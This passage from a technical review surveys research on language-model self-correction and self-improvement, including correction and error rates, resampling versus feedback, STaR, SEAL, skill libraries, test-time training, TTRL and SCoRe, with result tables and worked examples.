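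Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had already derived an equivalent formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated both rates from a single round of correction, and the predicted curve closely matched accuracy over five rounds. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, accuracy still converged to the same value. They also gave the loop a perfect checker, so it never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This sets ε to zero, and the limit becomes 1 for any correction rate above zero. This is why loops with an answer key look so successful when they have enough attempts.

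The correction loop doesn't change κ or ε. They depend on the weights, the prompts, the source of feedback and the kind of task, all fixed before the first draft. Repeating the loop only moves the accuracy of the current answers towards a limit that κ and ε determine. After the reset, accuracy starts again from its original level.

### Why strong models have less to gain

As a model's accuracy rises, self-correction has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) reports that a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. By the threshold above, a round of correction lowers accuracy if the weaker model breaks more than about 14% of its right answers, or if the stronger one breaks more than about 1%.

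Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, used the same accounting to re-examine GPT-4's result on GSM8K. In the first round without an answer key, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. The round broke between eight and 17 right answers, depending on how many of the nine wrong ones it fixed. The published totals don't show the exact number, so Reitich recommends that researchers record the result for each question before and after every step.

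Liu and Meng tested self-correction on two sets of maths problems and a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, and included newer models. Self-correction lowered accuracy unless ε was below about 0.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini, a prompt that told the model to verify its answer first cut ε from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The researchers supplied this prompt, so the drop in ε did not come from the correction loop itself. Preventing the damage also did little more than break even. Real gains require a higher correction rate, which Liu and Meng think probably has to come from training.

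The formula for one round is exact, but the long-run limit assumes that the rates stay constant, and they often don't. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, it fixed 32 answers and broke 114. When Mistral read Llama's, it fixed 263 and broke 10. The rates therefore depend on the combination of models, prompts and tasks, so a developer can't look them up for a model alone.

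Correction rates can also change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models get worse at judging their own answers over successive rounds, so that correction mostly breaks more answers than it fixes. In code repair, the programs that are still wrong after the first attempt are disproportionately ones the model struggles to fix. A correction rate measured in the first round would therefore overstate later gains.

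### Feedback or more attempts?

A correction loop calls the model several times, so part of its gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. A fair comparison gives a method without feedback the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer and 83.0% after a debate that used nine responses. A plain vote over nine independent responses scored higher, at 88.2%.

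That result does not hold everywhere. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared 34 configurations of self-consistency, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents, in which a model combines several proposed answers into one. It tested them on MMLU-Pro and BBH, two broad sets of reasoning questions. At equal computation, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 percentage points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. Self-consistency stopped improving earlier, and debate and mixture-of-agents had a larger advantage on more complicated tasks. The best result in the study was 7.1 points above a single chain of thought, at 20 times the computation. Chen and colleagues conclude from this study that choosing the right method for the budget matters more than adding rounds. They also cite work by Snell and colleagues in which spending computation on revision and search helped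 more than spending the same amount on a larger model.

These comparisons treat feedback as a single package, although a failed program, its test results and an instruction to try again might each have a different effect. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated them with a design borrowed from drug trials. He took three small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 290 cases in which none of eight sampled programs had passed the visible tests. Each kind of retry then got four new attempts per case. In the placebo condition, the prompt contained the failed program and the same number of bullet points as the real feedback, but with generic content. A case counted as solved if any of the four programs passed both the visible tests and a hidden set. His reported totals and differences give these results:

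| What the model saw on each retry | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Only the original problem | 26 |
| Failed program and facts from running it | 26 |
| Failed program and placebo bullets | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

Showing a model only its failed program made the next attempt worse than a fresh start. Adding facts from the tests made up for this harm but did no better than discarding the failure and sampling again. Fresh sampling also used less compute, because its prompts were shorter and İşcan matched only the amount of text the models generated. The tie at 26 doesn't prove that the two methods are equivalent, and the advantage of real facts over the placebo reversed in a small separate sample.

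*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a different result for that last comparison. Its experiments, also on small code models, found no detectable difference between real feedback and a placebo, though they confirm that blind resampling beats self-repair on an equal budget. Feedback was harmful only in the models below 7 billion parameters. Because both studies tested small models, they can't settle the question for large ones, which may make much better use of an error message. Resampling could explain the code-repair results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because most of the repaired programs were for problems the model sometimes solved anyway. But feedback could also explain them, since it should help more on easier problems too.

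*PACE* (2026) compared 516 published configurations of systems with several cooperating agents against simpler baselines. In 356 cases, a baseline scored at least as high while using no more of a known resource. Another 51 configurations beat the baselines on an equal or smaller budget, and the remaining 109 comparisons were inconclusive. The configurations are not all independent experiments, and one group of researchers supplied 180 of them. Many of the 356 may still have improved on a single answer.

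## How can a correction be turned into a lasting change?

A correction lasts beyond the reset only if something copies it into the retained state S. There are two main ways to do this. Developers can train the model on its own output, which changes the weights, or the harness can store what worked as text or code and load it into later prompts.

### Training on the majority answer

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, took the first route with PaLM, one of the models from the original self-consistency experiments. PaLM wrote 32 solutions to each of a set of training questions without answers, and software picked the most common final answer to each question. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on every solution that reached that answer, without checking whether the answer was right.

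In one example, the question is what a family pays for a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses with a 20% tip. Two of three sampled solutions add the tip to the whole $90 bill and get $108. The third leaves out the appetiser and gets $96. The method keeps the two solutions that agree as training data and drops the third.

This filter keeps wrong answers when they get the most votes. It still works because answers with more votes were more often correct on GSM8K's training questions and also supply more of the training data. If 30 solutions to a question agree, all 30 enter the training set, but if the largest agreeing group has eight, only those eight do.

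| PaLM on GSM8K test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer without reasoning | 17.9% | 32.2% |
| One solution with reasoning | 56.5% | 73.5% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% | 82.1% |

After training, a single sampled solution was almost as accurate as a vote among sampled solutions had been before. In the notation S′ = U(S, e), e is the set of sampled solutions, U is the vote followed by fine-tuning, and S′ is the new set of weights. Training did not use the test questions, and each question starts with the same prompt as before, so the gain must come from the weights. Voting still helps the trained model, but it adds 8.6 points, down from 17.9 before training.

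To find out which other tasks benefit, Huang, Gu and colleagues trained one model on questions from six datasets and tested it on six others. Accuracy rose on all six, with the largest gains where the new task resembled one in the training mixture. The mixture included two datasets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points on two more of this kind, ANLI-A1 and MNLI. The gains were 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 points on the three test sets that the researchers describe as significantly different from anything in the mixture.

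Most of the improvement depended on the written reasoning. Training the model on final answers alone raised its GSM8K accuracy to only 61.6%, compared with 73.5% when the reasoning was included. The solutions also helped other models. Fine-tuning a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model on them raised its score from 29.7% to 57.4%, slightly above what the 540-billion-parameter model had scored with one solution before this training.

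### STaR: keeping the reasoning that led to a right answer

If the answers to the training questions are available, there is no need for a vote. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, a method whose name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, used them as the filter and repeated the training over many rounds. Their model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model reads a few worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each training question.
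2. Software keeps the reasoning that led to the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the software reveals the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model now reaches that answer, the reasoning joins the training set with the hint removed.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on the new training set, and the resulting model starts the next round.

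The hints keep the loop from stalling. Without them, a question that the model never answers correctly contributes no training data, so the model cannot learn from it. When the model can see the answer, it can reason backwards from it.

Step 4 always returns to the original GPT-J, so no round inherits the previous round's weights. Zelikman and colleagues chose this to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The improvement passes from one round to the next through the training set. A better model solves more questions, and its solutions train a fresh copy of GPT-J. The filter, the hints and the training procedure stay the same in every round.

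| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this brought GPT-J close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. GPT-J's score may be slightly inflated, because Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until performance stopped rising and reported the best result, and the CommonsenseQA scores come from the development set, which researchers commonly use to make such choices. In a separate test on adding two numbers, accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. After further training on somewhat longer sums, the model also solved many problems with nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any it had trained on.

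Checking only the final answer lets solutions with bad reasoning into the training data. On CommonsenseQA, a guess is right about one time in five, and whatever the model wrote before a lucky guess is kept. Sampling more varied solutions produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and models trained on them did worse. The starting model must also be able to solve some of the questions already. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve this way even on addition.

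### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

PaLM and GPT-J trained on solutions to problems. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, or SEAL, had a model decide what it should train on when it meets new material. The model reads a passage and generates a "self-edit", which can contain training examples, settings for the training run, or both. Software then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit:

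θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ stands for the weights, SE for the self-edit, and SFT for supervised fine-tuning (training on example texts). An outer loop improves the self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits. The researchers apply each one to a separate copy of the model and test that copy on questions about the passage. They then train the model to produce the self-edit that worked best for each passage. They run this loop twice.

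SEAL can therefore retain both the content of a passage, which the inner update stores in θ′, and a better way of writing self-edits, which the outer loop trains into the model. Since the self-edits are part of the improver U, the outer loop changes U. The rule for changing it, to train on the best of five, stays fixed.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, learned from encyclopedia passages by listing their implications. It then answered questions without seeing the passages again. The questions covered 200 passages that the outer loop had not used. One version of the experiment trained a separate copy of the model for each passage, and the other trained a single copy on all 200.

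| Training data | One passage per copy | 200 passages in one copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect, although the model can easily answer the questions when the passage is in its context. Restating the content as implications helped considerably, and the outer loop added another 7.3 points for single passages. SEAL leads GPT-4.1 by about seven of the 974 questions in the single-passage column and by more in the other column.

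The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The self-edit specified how to vary the example grids and how to set up the training. After the outer loop, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct solution, up from 20% before it. These percentages come from 40 self-edits on eight puzzles. The researchers had picked those puzzles because the small model could solve them after a hand-designed update. Each weight update served only one puzzle, so the lasting result is the model's skill at writing self-edits.

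In the single-passage and puzzle tests, every self-edit starts from the same model, so a new update can't damage an earlier one. To test what happens when updates accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on eight passages in sequence, retesting it on all the earlier passages after each update. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what earlier training had stored.

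The outer loop does not penalize this, because it scores a self-edit only on the passage at hand. An update can therefore raise the score on the new passage while lowering J(S), the expected performance across all the system's tasks. *STABLE* (2025) treats the missing check as a central weakness of SEAL and adds a gate that measures how much each proposed edit disturbs the model, then rejects or scales down those that disturb it too much.

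### Sharpening: paying once for repeated computation

PaLM could improve by training on answers it had produced itself. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer an explanation that they call sharpening. A model is often better at judging a response than at producing a good one, so finding its good responses takes many samples. Training can make the model produce them directly, so the search has to be done only once.

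Let p(y | x) be the probability that the original model responds to prompt x with y, and let r(y | x) be a self-reward, a score computed from the original model alone. Votes, the model's confidence and the model's own verdict on a response are all possible scores. A sharpened model is one that approximately returns

ŷ(x) = arg max over y of r(y | x)

Huang, Block and colleagues prove their theorems for the simplest score, r(y | x) = log p(y | x), which makes the target the response that is most likely under the original model. They count the training as successful if, on all but a small fraction ε of prompts, the new model gives this response with probability at least 1 − δ.

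They analyse two ways of getting there. One is to draw N responses per prompt, keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune on it. The other is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for high-scoring responses and penalises it for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result is

p_β(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose there are three possible responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1 the exponent is 2, and the new probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 (rounded). With β = 0.5 they are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. As β approaches zero, the probability of the first response approaches one. This training makes the model more accurate if the first response is correct, but if the second is correct, the chance of a right answer falls from 0.3 to 0.17 with β = 0.5.

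Huang, Block and colleagues describe this score as stylised. It rates whole responses instead of final answers, and choosing the most probable output had helped GPT-3 much less than voting did. Even so, picking the most likely of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding in their tests across seven models and six tasks. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses also improved performance where they tried it.

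The results for PaLM allow a rough estimate of when training starts to save computation. Sampling 32 solutions for each of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions produces about 239,000 solutions. After training, one solution is nearly as accurate as a vote among 32 was before, so each new question needs 31 fewer solutions. The savings therefore match the initial sampling after about 7,700 questions. Counting the computation used for fine-tuning would raise this number.

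Sharpening adds no new information in the sense of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Here the source is the world and the signal is the original model's weights. The sampled responses depend only on the weights, the prompts and random numbers, so training on them can't teach the model a fact about the world that the weights don't already contain in some form. Accuracy can still rise, because a model may contain an answer without being likely to produce it. The probability of a given response is easy to calculate, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no efficient general method is known.

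How far sharpening can go depends on how likely the best response was to begin with. The paper measures this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x)

where y* is the response with the highest score. If y* has probability 0.01, it appears about once in 100 samples. If it has probability one in a million, it takes about a million samples to find. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any method that only samples responses to randomly drawn prompts and reads off their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this cost.

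The argument covers only the model's outputs, and in practice the prompts come from outside. Huang, Gu and colleagues tested how much that matters by having PaLM invent its own training questions from ten real ones. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 66.2%, compared with 73.5% when the model trained on the real questions. STaR and SEAL use more outside information, with STaR relying on an answer key and SEAL on new passages and, in the outer loop, questions about them with reference answers. Zweiger and colleagues argue that a model's ability to evaluate itself limits purely internal methods, and that learning from external data has more room to grow.

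### Storing skills and strategies outside the weights

An agent can also keep a correction without training. *Voyager* (2023) is an agent that writes programs to control a character in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools from them. One component proposes a task suited to the agent's surroundings and possessions, a second writes a program for it, and a third checks the outcome and explains any failure, such as having too little iron to make a sword. The agent then revises the program and tries again, according to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later system based on Voyager.

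Until a program succeeds, Voyager's process resembles Reflexion, and its revisions are within-episode corrections. After a success, Voyager saves the finished program in a skill library. It can retrieve the program for later tasks and build on it, so a program for a complex task can reuse programs for simpler ones. The language model's weights never change. Voyager retains the library instead, and each program in it has worked at least once.

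The researchers tested the library by giving the agent unfamiliar tasks in a new Minecraft world. This is a clear reset boundary, because the agent loses everything it had built and collected but keeps its programs. According to the paper, Voyager could use the library to solve the tasks from scratch, while other methods struggled to generalise.

Programs suit a game with a fixed set of commands, but for other work, *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, stores advice in a playbook, a growing document of strategies that the harness puts into the prompt. The system attempts tasks, reflects on the results and edits the playbook. Developers can build the playbook in advance and use it as a standing prompt, or let an agent add to it as memory while working. ACE improved results over strong baselines by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. Any later task that loads the playbook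 can benefit, even if it doesn't resemble the tasks that produced the entries.

ACE edits its playbook in small steps to avoid what the paper calls context collapse. If a model rewrites the whole document after each task, every version loses a little detail, and the losses add up. Models also tend to write short summaries, which leave out the specific knowledge that made a note useful.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) gives four reasons to store experience as text instead of in weights. People can read it, it takes effect without a training run, developers can move it between systems, and it is immune to catastrophic forgetting. The last claim is true of the weights, which don't change, but the text can still undergo context collapse, which is also a kind of forgetting. The advantage of text is that developers can easily save old versions and see exactly what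 a rewrite removed.

### Do models write useful skills?

Many coding agents can now load "skills", folders of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or reference files. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skills help by having agents attempt the same tasks with and without them. Each attempt ran in a fresh copy of the environment, and automatic tests scored the results.

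The benchmark has grown since its first release. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, gives the earlier results, from seven combinations of model and harness. Agents passed 24.3% of tasks on average without skills and 40.6% with human-written ones, a gain of 16.2 points (the figures are rounded). Skills that the models wrote for themselves gave no benefit, with a pass rate 1.3 points lower than with no skills at all. In the later version, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations, human-written skills raised the average from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Li and colleagues tested model-written skills on three of those combinations:

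| Agent and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with model-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The gain from human-written skills would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The skills also ranked in the top quarter of those available, by the researchers' own quality score.

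The losses from model-written skills have several causes. In this condition, one session of the model read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A new session then attempted the task with only those skills. Li and colleagues examined the records and found that some skills contained confident mistakes. The other causes they found did not concern the quality of the advice. Some solvers never discovered the skills, and some of the writing had displaced work on the task.

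In SkillsBench, unlike in Voyager and ACE, the model wrote its advice before anyone had tried the task, so it had no success or failure to learn from. Voyager, for example, saves a program only after checking that it worked. SkillsBench is therefore good evidence that models are poor at writing instructions in advance, but it doesn't test whether they can turn experience into useful notes.

### When keeping a change does harm

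Even carefully written skills can lower performance. In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with human-written skills than without. Some skills prescribed a much heavier procedure than the task needed, some replaced a better approach the agent would have used by default, and some directed the agent to software it couldn't debug. Skills also helped less when a task had many of them or when they were written as comprehensive documentation. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, those with four or more gained 10.1, and comprehensive documentation added only 0.7.

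A growing library also makes it harder for the agent to pick the right entry. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work on larger libraries in which agents failed because they selected the wrong skills during a task, not just because the extra text crowded the prompt. Saving every success may therefore make the saved skills harder to use.

Damage to weights is harder to see, because the usual test may not reveal it. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) checked whether models got worse in other ways as their scores rose. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths, coding and general-knowledge questions. The first round was ordinary training on the datasets' own solutions. In later rounds, the models trained on solutions they had generated themselves, which were checked against the correct answers. The study compared three methods for these rounds: fine-tuning on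 right answers, training on pairs of right and wrong answers so that the model comes to prefer the right one, and alternating between the two.

All three methods improved accuracy on a single attempt, the usual measure. Mistral-7B scored 61.8% on GSM8K after the first round, and its best later scores were 68.9% with fine-tuning, 71.0% with pairs and 72.8% with alternation. Accuracy generally levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

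The researchers then collected the problems that a later version of Mistral solved in one attempt but the first-round version did not. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the first-round version solved nearly all of them. The researchers concluded that the training had hardly taught the model to solve new problems and had mostly made it more likely to give right answers it could already produce, as the sharpening account would predict. The result means little for CommonsenseQA, where 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one. It is more convincing for maths and code, where guessing rarely works.

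The training also made the solutions more alike. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 solutions per problem and measured how much they varied in wording, in meaning and, for maths, in the equations they used. Variety fell over the rounds on all three measures, among both right and wrong solutions. This can weaken correction at inference time, because voting and repeated attempts work only if the samples differ. Huang, Gu and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in PaLM. After training, voting worked best when sampling was much more random than before, which they attributed to a narrower range of outputs. But voting was still more accurate than before training, so a loss of variety doesn't always outweigh the gain in accuracy.

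In the final test, Wu and colleagues measured transfer to harder material by training Mistral on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and testing it on algebra problems from a more advanced set. Fine-tuning and alternation significantly reduced its accuracy on these problems. PaLM, by contrast, had improved on all six unfamiliar datasets. That experiment used a far larger model, one round of training and a mixture of six datasets, and any of these differences could explain why its gains transferred better.

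Training on pairs raised overall accuracy on the algebra problems, but Wu and colleagues argue that this gain came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones. They base this on a ratio:

gap = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1

The gap widened during training, but it can widen even when accuracy rises at both levels. If level 1 improved from 50% to 60% and level 5 from 10% to 11%, the gap would grow from 0.80 to 0.82 even though the model had also improved on the hardest problems. A wider gap shows that training disproportionately benefited easy problems, but not that accuracy on hard ones fell.

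## Which methods fall between the two?

Whether a method's gain lasts does not depend only on whether the method changes the model's weights. Voyager carried its programs into new worlds without changing its model's weights, while SEAL updated the weights for each ARC puzzle but did not use the update again. Several other methods mix temporary and lasting changes, and classifying them requires knowing what the system resets and when.

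### Weights that last for one task

Test-time training updates a model after it receives a test input and before it answers. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for image classifiers given pictures unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy ones. Because the test image has no label, software rotates it by a multiple of 90 degrees and the model learns to predict the angle, which serves as the label. This adjusts layers that the model also uses to recognise the object.

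Sun and colleagues tested two versions, which differ mainly in where each update starts. The standard version always starts from the original weights and discards the updated ones after the prediction, so the update belongs to the working state c. The online version starts from the weights left by the previous image, so they are part of the retained state S. On corrupted photographs, the online version's accuracy was still rising towards the end of a stream of 50,000 images. The standard version cannot accumulate gains in this way. However, the online version depends on the next image having a similar kind of corruption, as the researchers acknowledge.

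Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied the standard version of test-time training to language models. An ARC puzzle comes with two to seven solved examples. Their software removes one example, turns it into a practice question, and makes variants by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. It then trains an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and uses it only for that puzzle. Accuracy rose by 27.5 percentage points on 80 puzzles, and from 50.5% to 57.8% on BIG-Bench Hard.

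A single adapter trained on examples from many tasks at once solved seven fewer ARC puzzles than separate adapters for each task, but it outperformed them on BIG-Bench Hard. Sharing an adapter between tasks can therefore help or hurt, depending on the tasks.

*Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes another ARC system that combines lasting and temporary training. The researchers first fine-tuned a Llama model on ARC-style puzzles for 15 hours. At test time, the system trained the model for about 12 more seconds on each puzzle's examples. It started from the same fine-tuned model each time, so these later weight changes did not carry over to the next puzzle.

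In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reset for agents that choose which software tool to call. Their method, Test-Time Self-Improvement, compares the model's confidence in its two best options. If the gap is small, the model writes a similar question and answer, trains an adapter on them and then answers the original question. The method restores the original weights before the next question. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 54.7% to 60.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

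On one of these benchmarks, SealTool, the system generated 190 training examples for 294 test questions and scored 72.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 13,000 examples gave 70.2%. Acikgoz and colleagues report this as 68 times fewer training examples, but that ratio applies only to a test of this size. The fine-tuned model keeps what it learned, whereas Test-Time Self-Improvement has to train again for every uncertain question, even one it has seen before. At the same rate, it would have used 13,000 examples after about 20,000 questions.

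Putting the generated example into the prompt, without any training, raised accuracy on SealTool from 66.4% to 68.4%. The adapter produced a larger gain, but that gain did not last any longer.

### Weights that last for a test set

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, keeps its updates for longer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each benchmark question 64 times and used the most common answer as the label. Each sampled answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights, and the updated model's answers determine the labels for the next round. This resembles the method Huang, Gu and colleagues used on PaLM, except that the model trains on the test questions and the labels can change as it improves.

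Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, which contains competition maths problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the broader MATH-500. It fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The model was tested on the same questions it trained on, although it never saw their answers. The scores show that the weights retained something from round to round, but not that the gains extend to new questions.

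Zuo and colleagues trained a model with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) on one benchmark and evaluated it on others, and they report substantial improvements on all of them. They trained separately for each benchmark, but they describe no step that restores the original weights afterwards. TTRL therefore makes a persistent change, even though its name includes "test-time", which refers to the source of the training questions.

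Keeping the weights also makes a wrong majority vote more harmful. In self-consistency it spoils only one answer, whereas in TTRL it becomes a training signal. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer can be rewarded and gain votes over successive rounds.

Zuo and colleagues argue that the rewards can be accurate even when the label is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answer would have given. If one of ten samples is right, two share a wrong answer, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, the shared wrong answer wins the vote. The seven scattered answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so seven of the ten rewards are accurate.

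However, both samples that receive a reward of 1 in this example are wrong, and the only correct sample receives 0. Training on this question therefore favours the wrong answer, so the high reward accuracy is weaker evidence of a reliable training signal than it seems.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of wrong labels. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the sample may be too small to show which answer is most probable.

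### Training a model to find one solution

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single problem to find one excellent solution. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs for 50 steps. At each step, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates an adapter. TTT-Discover also stores the attempts and starts later ones from those that look promising. A run costs about $500.

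One problem was to speed up TriMul, a calculation used in protein-structure prediction, on graphics processors (GPUs). The best program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a past competition. Further experiments separated the effects of training and reusing solutions:

| Search method | Best running time, in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Training and reuse of earlier solutions | 1,203 |
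| Reuse without training | 2,061 |
| Training without reuse | 5,274 |
| Neither | 5,352 |

The weight updates therefore helped a great deal, but only when the search could also build on earlier solutions.

A model trained in this way may not be worth keeping. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. TTT-Discover instead maximises, for each starting point,

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how strongly the best attempts count. Suppose one model always earns 0.5, while another earns 2 on a tenth of its attempts and nothing on the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.2. With β = 5, however, the first scores 2.5 and the second about 7.7, so the training would prefer a model that usually fails.

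That suits a search for one record-breaking solution. The algorithm returns the best solution rather than the trained model, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call "merely a means" to the solution. They do not state in the main text what happens to the weights afterwards. Someone could save the adapter, but the experiments measure only the solutions it helped to find and do not test it on other problems.

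A later method, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), trains even less of the system. At test time, it updates only the weights of a small model that proposes high-level changes, and the model that writes the solutions stays fixed. The output is again the best solution found.

### A lasting skill of making temporary corrections

Training can also improve self-correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction that there might be an error, and answers again. The method uses an answer key only during training.

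Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections barely worked. The models learned to give a good first answer and then leave it almost unchanged. Some also learned to fix the mistakes in their training examples, which came from an earlier model, but not their own new mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first and revised answers addressed this mismatch, but it didn't stop models from leaving their first answer almost unchanged, because a model can earn full reward by getting that answer right and repeating it.

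SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for changing how it produces the first. The model can then raise its reward only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, the reward for the second answer is:

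| First answer → second answer | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −2 |

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems and tested it on 500 others:

| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answer | Second answer | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
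| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The paper's main reported gain, 15.6 percentage points, is the change in the effect of revising, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Most of it came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The two-state model's error-introduction rate ε fell from 30% of right answers to about 2%, while its correction rate κ rose from just under 10% of wrong answers to 14.5%. Both stages contributed, since revising added only 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

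The skill also transferred to a different set of coding problems. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, where the gain from revising rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

SCoRe's improvement in κ and ε is in the weights, so it survives the reset and helps with new problems. The corrections themselves are lost, and because these tests used greedy decoding, the model would make the same mistake if given the same problem again and have to correct it again.

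*Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) extended this kind of training to longer series of revisions. Its method, ExIt, trains the model on one revision at a time. It reuses the model's partial solutions as starting points, favouring those from which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Some versions also prompt the model for a substantially different solution, which keeps the training examples varied.

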